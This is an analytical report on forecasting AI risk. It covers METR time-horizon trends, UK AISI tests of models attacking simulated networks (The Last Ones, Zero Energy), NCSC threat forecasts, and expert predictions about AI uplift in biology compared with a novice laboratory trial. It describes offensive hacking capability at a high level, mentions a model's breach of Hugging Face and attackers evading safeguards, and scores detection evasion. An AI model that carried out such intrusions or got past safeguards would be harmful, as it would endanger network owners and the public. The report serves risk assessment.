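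Even in programming, code that passes its tests may not be acceptable. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* examined agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. At that rate, a score of 79% would mean that only about 40% of the bugs had acceptable fixes.

The writer Ramez Naam makes a much stronger criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). He compares horizons at 80% success with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. He uses the best models' scores on Epoch AI's index to estimate a METR horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. The companies' data imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When he compares the same models, the gap is smaller but still 33-fold for OpenAI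 and 41-fold for Google. He concludes that the charts are badly misleading about the present and the future.

Some gap is unsurprising, because employees' tasks often depend on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with existing code. METR designs its tasks to need none of these, so that the comparison between people and models is fair, and it warns that its horizons don't apply to a typical professional's job. Some workplace requests may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is an estimate from another index, not a measurement by METR.

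It matters more to a forecaster whether workplace horizons grow as fast as METR's. If they do, a 133-fold gap is about seven doublings, so workplaces would lag by roughly two and a half years at 4.3 months per doubling. If they grow much more slowly, the lag will keep getting longer. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than it would have if it had followed METR's trend. However, METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though the horizons differed greatly in length. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish whether workplace horizons will keep pace with METR's.

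The answer may differ from one danger to another. Hacking is closer to METR's tasks than most office work is, because an attacker can tell at once whether a break-in has worked. The UK's AI Security Institute tracks a separate time horizon for hacking. Choosing a promising direction for AI research, by contrast, takes the kind of judgement that models still lacked in November.

### If computing power grows more slowly

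The horizon's growth could also slow if training compute stopped growing four- to sixfold a year. Chips, electricity or money will presumably limit compute growth at some point. The horizon's growth might slow sooner because of reinforcement learning, which companies could increase very quickly while it was a small part of their spending on compute. Once it is a large part, it can't grow much faster than the total.

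A simple model gives a rough estimate of how slower compute growth would affect the time horizon. If compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles 2.3 times a year. A horizon that doubles every 4.3 months doubles 2.8 times a year, or 1.2 times for each doubling of compute. If that ratio stays the same and compute growth slows to twofold a year, the horizon will double 1.2 times a year, or once every ten months.

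This is a pessimistic assumption about research, because better training methods also contribute to progress. It makes sense if researchers need ever more compute to find those methods through experiments. If half of the growth instead continued regardless of compute, the doubling time would be about six months. The table shows how long it would take to go from a 40-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours.

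| Assumption | Doubling time | Time to reach a working year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing fivefold a year | 4.3 months | 2 years |
| Compute growth slows to twofold, and half of progress depends on it | 6 months | 2.8 years |
| Compute growth slows to twofold, and all progress depends on it | 10 months | 4.7 years |

Past data can't show which assumption is right. Compute and the horizon both grew almost exponentially, as did much else in the AI industry, so a forecaster can't separate the effect of compute from the effects of better methods or more researchers. METR rejects an S-shaped curve for the horizon because it has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that if such a curve were fitted only to its early, exponential part, small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings.

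AI could also offset a slowdown by doing more of the research. In METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper that models whether this feedback could become self-sustaining. If it did, the horizon could grow faster than any of METR's published rates, even while compute growth slowed.

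## The UK's estimates of AI hacking ability and the record of attacks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, uses METR's method to measure models' hacking ability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

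The two rates have very different implications for a year's progress:

- Doubling every 8 months: 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times as long
- Doubling every 4.7 months: 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times as long

Over two years, the first rate implies an 8-fold increase and the second a 34-fold increase. An official who used the first rate to plan two years ahead would have had to roughly quadruple the estimate three months later.

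AISI calls its fitted curve "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". But it also says it tracks the rate of progress to help governments prepare, and anyone preparing for next year has to assume some rate.

### How AISI measures hacking

The tasks are self-contained exercises in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. The longest takes a person about 12 hours.

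AISI's main measure is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this was 16 minutes. Its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, would be about five times as long if success fell with task length as steeply as in the invented example in the METR section. If success falls equally steeply for every model, the two horizons always differ by the same factor and so double at the same speed. This is consistent with AISI's November estimate, which put the doubling time at 8 months for both.

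The 80% level matters more if a failed attempt would alert the defenders. For an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, 50% is enough, because at least one of five independent attempts will then succeed 97% of the time.

AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so the limit restricts how much a model can read and write. The limit keeps results comparable between older and newer models. Without it, the newest models solve so many of the tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

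The limit of 2.5 million tokens is low compared with what an attacker could afford. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports a later AISI test in which a typical run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that price, 2.5 million tokens cost about $6, very little for work that could take an expert a day or more.

### What a larger budget does to the trend

In a separate study, Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to 291 hacking tasks with the help of ten professional security experts. The Decoder reports in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* that raising the token budget from two million to ten million increased the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours.

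Lyptus found that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, it would take ten months to grow from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, so a forecaster who assumed the smaller budget would have underestimated an attacker using the larger one by ten months of progress.

A tight token limit can also make growth in the horizon look slower. Suppose an old model has a horizon of 1 hour on a small budget and 1.5 hours on a large one, because it soon gets stuck and wastes the extra tokens. A newer model uses them better, and its horizon is 2 hours on the small budget and 6 hours on the large one. The horizon has then doubled once on the small budget and twice on the large one. AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from more tokens, so the doubling time for a well-funded attacker may be shorter than any published figure.

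| Estimate for hacking tasks | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times | 5.5 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 19 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 34 times |

Lyptus's recent rate lies between AISI's two estimates. AISI also calculated an 80% doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 from METR's software tasks. This agreement makes it unlikely that the fast growth is specific to one set of tasks. It is weaker evidence about future growth, because all three groups tested many of the same companies' models, and a surprising new model would depart from all three trends at once.

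### Two models that broke the trend

AISI checked whether its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months depended on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model changed the estimate much. This check can't show whether later models will follow the trend, and the next two exceeded it by a wide margin.

The longest tasks show most clearly how much faster models improved than either trend predicted. Going from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, which would have lasted until around the end of August 2027 on the faster trend and early 2029 on the slower one. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was solving all six of the tasks estimated at eight hours or more on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and the sixth too once AISI removed the limit.

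This comparison probably exaggerates the jump somewhat. It uses only six tasks and a single starting point, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may have been below the trend. AISI also had few measurements of how long the tasks take people, so some may be easier than their estimated length suggests.

AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. It could hardly tell from its tasks, because a model that solves all the longest ones could have a horizon of 12 hours or 100. AISI also said its evidence does not show how fast models will improve from now on, when they will reach a given level of skill, or "how these capabilities will translate against defended, real-world systems". Forecasters most want to know the first two. AISI has a different kind of test for the third.

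### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model has to plan an attack, carry out many steps in order and recover when one fails. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that the institute started building its own ranges because capture-the-flag exercises were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented how defenders monitor a network.

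The first two ranges were small networks without active defences, and the model started with access to them. One, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The other, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 attempts | not solved |
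| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not solved |

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the earlier version's score. If all 32 steps must succeed and each is independent of the others, a 30% success rate requires about 96.3% reliability per step, and a 60% rate about 98.4%. A modest improvement on each step could therefore have doubled the number of completed attacks. With only ten attempts each, the difference could also be due to chance, though chance is less likely to explain the first solutions of Cooling Tower.

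Both versions had the same name, which complicates trend lines based on one release date per model. AISI concluded that capability can jump notably without a new model release.

AISI then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route for models to find, and it followed many of the defensive practices that experts recommend.

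On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

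De Zoete's expectation was also a forecast, though he gave no date. It came from people whose estimates had already been overtaken in the spring. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing.

### What a pass or a fail adds

A forecaster who knows from a trend line that a model's horizon is 12 hours still has to guess whether it can combine many skills to take over a whole network. A pass on a range is evidence that it can. Zero Energy showed that two models could do this in at least one reasonably well-secured case. AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's decision to place both models at the critical level for cybersecurity.

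The test conditions limit what this result shows. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. The range was small and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start with access to it, which should show how much the error helped.

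The lack of a security team in Zero Energy may matter most, because it left out the skill of evading detection. An attacker who takes 15 hours to get through an unwatched network might be caught within an hour if a security team were watching. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, found almost no progress on this skill in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 52% on evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the score on short challenges in simulated network attacks rose from 94% to 100%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

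A failure is harder to interpret than a pass. AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would pass 12 out of 12 attempts about 5% of the time.

A pass also provides little evidence about the rate of progress. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September, so within about two months OpenAI's released models went from never solving Zero Energy to always solving it. A forecaster who had only the older model's score of zero would have had no trend to extrapolate. AISI recovers some of this information by counting how many of the 32 steps on The Last Ones a model completes, since that number can rise long before any model finishes the range.

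Time and cost can also show progress after the pass rate has reached 100%. Zorz gives the medians for Zero Energy:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time per solution | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Cost per solution | 429 dollars | 168 dollars |

The cost fell by about 60% between two models released less than three months apart. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the cost of a successful attack may be more useful to forecast than task length, because it is closer to what limits an ordinary criminal.

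### What the NCSC predicted

The NCSC has published forecasts of AI's effect on real attacks since January 2024. It uses the fixed terms of British intelligence assessments, each of which stands for a range of probabilities. "Unlikely" means roughly 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90%, and "almost certain" 95% or more.

The first forecast was the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which covered the period to 2025. The NCSC said AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks. It considered more advanced uses unlikely before 2025, and highly likely to remain restricted to groups with expertise, resources and good training data. It assumed there would be no major AI breakthrough in that time.

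The emphasis on training data now looks dated. It made sense if attackers had to train their own hacking models, which only a well-resourced state could do. But the models that solved Zero Energy are general-purpose products. The obstacles to using one in an attack are the developer's safeguards and its checks on who gets fuller access.

In May 2025, the NCSC extended its forecast in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. On 24 November 2026, it reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated tools designed to test a network's defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but exploited no new weaknesses.

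| NCSC judgement of May 2025, for the period to 2027 | Probability wording | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes break-ins more efficient, so attacks become more frequent and intense | Almost certain | Held |
| AI improves existing methods instead of creating new kinds of attack | Highly likely | Held so far |
| AI hacking tools spread to a wider range of attackers | Highly likely | Held |
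| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag | Realistic possibility | Unresolved |
| Someone develops fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish | Unlikely | Early in simulation, disputable in the real world |

Most of the judgements that held were safe ones, because attackers were already using AI in 2025 and a tool that saves them time tends to produce more attacks. The second judgement was riskier and deserves more credit, because a new class of attack could have disproved it.

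The NCSC's last judgement, that skilled people would need to "remain in the loop", was its boldest and the hardest to score. In AISI's tests, models compromised a simulated hardened network without human help, more than a year before the end of 2027. The nearest case outside a simulation is the OpenAI model's breach of Hugging Face. Whether either case counts against the judgement depends on the meaning of "advanced" and "fully automated", which the NCSC did not define.

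Even if the answer were clearly "yes", that would not prove the NCSC wrong, because events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. The judgement would still have been a poor guide for anyone who read "unlikely" as "safe to ignore". The NCSC did say in the same assessment that technical surprise was likely.

Shorter-range forecasts did well but gave little time to prepare. On 22 June 2026, the heads of the US, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies warned that attacks using powerful AI models could be months away (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). The rise that the NCSC described began less than three months later.

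### Whether capability became harm

The November report shows that AI is now contributing to real attacks, but not in the way the ranges measure. According to the NCSC, the tools give attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacks, and the rise came from old techniques becoming easier to use. The Zero Energy models used original research to get into a well-secured network, and nothing in the NCSC's account suggests that criminals were doing that by November.

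A forecaster who relied only on AISI's time horizon could therefore have predicted capability correctly and still expected the wrong kind of harm. The attacks so far depend less on the hardest task any model can do than on how cheaply a model can do easy tasks thousands of times. Lower prices let attackers make more attempts, which can increase expected losses even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

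It is hard to say how much harm has resulted, because "a marked rise" doesn't specify a figure. The NCSC does count some serious incidents. In a June 2026 lecture summarised in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May. That total covers attacks with and without AI, and the period ended before the rise began. Part of the rise could also be due to investigators getting better at recognising AI in an attack.

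Horne's forecast for 2028, given in the same lecture, was that attackers will likely use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology, at scale, across critical infrastructure. "Likely" leaves a 25–45% chance that this won't happen. The headline of the agency's own announcement, NCSC's *Cyber chief*, omits the word and says the UK is "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) uses "will" in its headline and "likely" in its summary. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, published after the lecture, is a full assessment of the period to 2028.

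This forecast will be easier to check than the one about fully automated attacks, because investigators can often tell whether a weakness was already known. They will still need to agree on how many incidents count as "at scale" and how much of the work AI must do. If attackers continue as they did this autumn, the forecast could come true well before 2028.

### How much warning open models leave

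The best models come with safeguards, and their developers can watch for misuse and close accounts. None of this works for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. The time between the first closed model with a dangerous capability and the first open one is therefore part of defenders' warning time.

The Decoder reports that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones in Lyptus's tests. Lyptus's doubling time since 2024 is also 5.7 months, so the best open model could do hacking tasks about half as long as the best closed model could. The lag is an estimate and may differ between long attacks and short exercises. The table shows when open models would match two closed ones if the lag were four to seven months.

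| Closed model | Date | Open equivalent after 4 months | After 5.7 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first to complete The Last Ones | April 2026 | August 2026 | Late September or October 2026 | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, solved Zero Energy | 3 September 2026 | Early January 2027 | Late February 2027 | Early April 2027 |

The first row closely fits the NCSC's report, since AI-assisted attacks began to rise in September, but the fit may be a coincidence. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and may not have needed a model as good as Claude Mythos Preview. The automated tools or the illegal resale of commercial models could explain the timing equally well.

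The second row shows that little of the lag may be left when a warning becomes public. AISI published the Zero Energy results 89 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Organisations would then have just under three months to improve their defences before an open model could match those results if the lag is 5.7 months, or about one month if it is four. OpenAI's own warning in August came earlier, but it concerned what the company could not rule out, and few organisations would replace old systems on that basis.

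The lag does not protect against attackers who use closed models, whether by evading the safeguards or by buying access from an illegal reseller. However, a downloaded model still needs expensive hardware, and running one for tens of millions of tokens may cost a criminal more than the $168 that AISI paid.

The lag also limits how useful new tests can be. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy. If a frontier model also solves the next range on its first attempt, open models may catch up before AISI builds a harder one.

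## Biological risk: expert forecasts against a benchmark and a laboratory trial

AISI can test whether a model can break into a simulated network. Nobody can test biological weapons risk so directly, because much of the work requires laboratory skill and a full attempt would itself be dangerous. Large epidemics caused by people are also too rare to show a trend to extend. Forecasters therefore rely heavily on expert judgement. In 2025, two of their predictions about AI and biology could be compared with real results. Experts had underestimated how well AI would do on a virology test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory.

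### What the experts forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a July 2025 survey of 22 superforecasters and 46 experts in biology and biosecurity (preventing the misuse or escape of dangerous organisms). Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory research. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated that chance again, assuming that AI had reached one of 13 capabilities by early 2026, or that it had enabled many non-experts to make a live virus.

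| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on orders of genetic material | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers were similar. A risk of 0.3% a year adds up to about 3% over a decade, and 1.5% a year to about 14%.

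In the two middle rows, the median risk is slightly lower if half of all non-experts can make live influenza than if AI does well on a test, even though the first sounds far more dangerous. The difference may be noise, or the experts may have taken the test result as a sign that AI had gained many other abilities, including the ability to help people more skilled than a novice. Either way, 1.5% is not a precise estimate of how much risk the test score adds.

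Experts forecast that safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The forecast assumes that developers keep the weights of frontier models private and make the models hard to trick into giving forbidden answers, and that major economies require companies selling genetic material to screen customers and orders. The assumption about weights was already doubtful in 2025. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025 scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of its closed frontier models on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, so more of the protection would have to come from screening.

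### A threshold reached five years early

The troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, which cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The model has to interpret an image in 172 of them. The questions leave out openly hazardous material, and the test measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out an attack.

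Most participants in the survey thought AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to compare models with teams of virologists, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched a top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached a second of the 13 capabilities, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

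Their risk forecasts and their timing forecasts do fit together. By the rules of probability, a forecaster's overall risk must be an average of her conditional ones:

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

Here q is the chance that AI reaches the test threshold by early 2026, and r is the risk if it doesn't. Even if r were zero, q could be at most 20%. Group medians don't have to obey this rule, but anyone who held both median views must have thought AI was unlikely to reach the threshold by then.

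Such a person should have raised her estimate for 2028 from 0.3% to about 1.5% after learning about o3. Whether that increase would have been right depends on how much practical help a model that scores well on the test gives.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory between June and August 2025. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone first got four hours of training in using AI, then up to 39 four-hour sessions to work out the tasks with no human teaching.

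Three core tasks represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus that cannot copy itself. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of participants who succeeded at all three tasks. The scientists judging the results did not know which group each sample came from. The percentages for individual tasks are from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*.

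| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2% (4 of 77)** | **6.6% (5 of 76)** |

The main result depends on only nine successes across the two groups. One more success in the AI group would have made the groups practically equal, and two more would have put the AI group ahead. Hong and colleagues estimate the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's at 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent both with AI cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters and with AI raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

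The researchers chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, far more than actually did. At the low rates observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from a rate of 6.6% to 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, to a rate of about 17%. The lack of a significant difference therefore rules out a very large effect but is weak evidence against a moderate one.

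### Signs of a smaller benefit

The secondary results suggest that AI may have helped somewhat. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where it succeeded about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at this task, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). The difference narrowly missed significance among all participants, and with so many comparisons, one significant result could easily arise by chance.

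Hong and colleagues also broke the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the early ones. Still, the pattern suggests AI helped people get started and get further, even when they didn't finish.

The researchers also fitted one statistical model to all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered measure. But it is probably the best single estimate of what AI added in mid-2025, and risk models of bioterrorism need this kind of estimate.

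### How 77 forecasters did

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | between the other two groups | between the other two groups |
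| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Chance could explain why the forecasts were too high for the internet group, but not for the AI group. If the internet group's true success rate were 12%, five or fewer of its 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time. If the AI group's true rate were 27%, about 21 of its 77 people should have succeeded, and the chance of four or fewer would be less than one in a million.

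The forecast of the relative effect is more consistent with the trial. The predicted rise from 12% to 27% is a 2.25-fold increase, which is inside the trial's interval. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices with AI would finish. They may also have been wrong that AI would double a novice's chances, as the pooled estimate of 1.42 suggests, but this is less certain.

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off in both columns, perhaps because people with years of experience forget how hard this work is for beginners. Yet they expected AI to multiply the success rate by only 1.3, while the superforecasters expected it to double. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the differences between them noisy. The researchers who designed the trial had expected higher success rates than the median forecaster did, even after running pilot tests and consulting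 experts.

### What happened to the risk estimates

The same forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

That median matches the experts' baseline in the earlier survey, even though o3 had since passed the test that those experts had expected to raise the risk to 1.5%. The respondents were not the same, the questions differed slightly, and some forecasters may not have known about o3. Still, the result suggests that conditional forecasts can exaggerate how much people will change their estimates when the condition is met. A regulator planning to tighten the rules once experts put the risk above 1% would have expected the test result to trigger the change, but it would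 not have.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 forecasters lowering their estimates, 30 keeping them the same and nine raising them. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, the figure fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The spread of answers narrowed considerably, but the forecasters had seen one another's predictions, so some may have adjusted their answers to match the group rather than in response to the evidence.

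The forecasts may have moved little because a novice's laboratory skill is only one of several things that affect the risk. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. Even with this fivefold uplift, the median forecast of the risk only roughly doubled, to 0.7%.

Nobody will be able to score these estimates for a long time. If 2028 passes without such an outbreak, a forecaster who said 0.1% will score hardly any better than one who said 1.5%. The predictions about the test and the trial are the only parts of the argument that anyone has checked.

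### Why the test and the laboratory disagreed

Hong and colleagues offer two main explanations. The first is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, while a novice may not know which facts matter, which follow-up question to ask, or when an answer is wrong. The second is that the participants may have used AI badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although most questions on the virology test depend on one. But participants who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

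Participants' opinions fit the first explanation fairly well. Those with AI thought it less useful in week eight than in week two, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Watching someone do a procedure may convey "tacit knowledge" that text cannot, the kind people normally acquire by practice.

In November 2026, a reanalysis of the participants' chats and notebooks attributed some of their failures to the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND examined the DNA task, in which participants had to choose materials from a list and pick a method before doing anything by hand. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that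 poor manual skill had stopped the other 44.

But many of the 56 had ordered several things, with the right ones among them, and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked in their last attempt. This changes the estimate of how hard the manual part was:

- By the original count: 12/56 ≈ 21% succeeded
- By the notebooks: 12/29 ≈ 41% succeeded

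A model should be good at choosing from a list, since this step requires no manual work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2025 models often gave wrong advice, especially when prompts were poorly written, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

By a rough calculation, choosing the right materials could have doubled the number of people in the AI group who completed the task. Sixty people in that group requested materials. If all of them had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same 41% rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12, compared with 14 in the internet group. If the success rate for all three core tasks had also doubled, it would have been about 11%. These estimates are probably too optimistic, because the 29 may also have been more careful workers. Even at these rates, most novices would have failed.

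Forecasters expected less than this. After seeing the results, their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in one in 2030. Half of them put the 2026 figure between 6% and 7.5%, a very narrow range given that one participant can change the result by more than a percentage point. They may have corrected too far after overestimating AI the first time.

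### Uplift studies since then

No repeat of the trial with newer models seems to have appeared by early December 2026, although Active Site says it is committed to running one. This is a serious gap because participants got GPT-5 only in August 2025, when the trial was more than half over, and models have improved since. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's index, compared with about 174 for the best models of November 2026.

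*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a large study of computer-based tasks, did find strong uplift. Novices worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

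The bottom of that interval is just above 2.62, the top of the laboratory trial's pooled estimate. The two results can't be compared exactly, because accuracy on a question and success at a bench task are different measures. Still, AI seems to help novices much more with biology done on a screen than with laboratory work.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a RAND exercise in which teams planned a biological attack on paper. Teams with both an AI model and the internet did not produce significantly better plans than teams with the internet alone. In 2024, sceptics could therefore point to a lack of uplift even in planning, but by 2026 their case depended mainly on laboratory evidence.

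Professional scientists also find AI less helpful in the laboratory than elsewhere, though they use it a great deal, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall covered in September 2026 in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Better tests may narrow the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory practice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks. Models still answer the questions on a screen, but the tasks are based on raw experimental data, because tests built on the tidy images in published papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous results of ordinary work.

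### What a test score can predict

The trial's main result supports people who distrust benchmarks as predictors of harm. A model that beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, as METR (2026) reports of o3, did not enable more novices to finish the core tasks. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* had already argued that knowledge is only one part of the chain leading to harm. The trial even left out some of the harder parts, since Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

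Those who take the scores as a warning reply that attackers' inexperience offers little protection. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this view some support, since 55% of novices learned to grow human cells using only the internet, many more than the researchers had expected for a task usually learned from a mentor. Nine of the 153 novices completed all three core tasks in at most 156 hours, whereas an attacker might have years and might start with more training.

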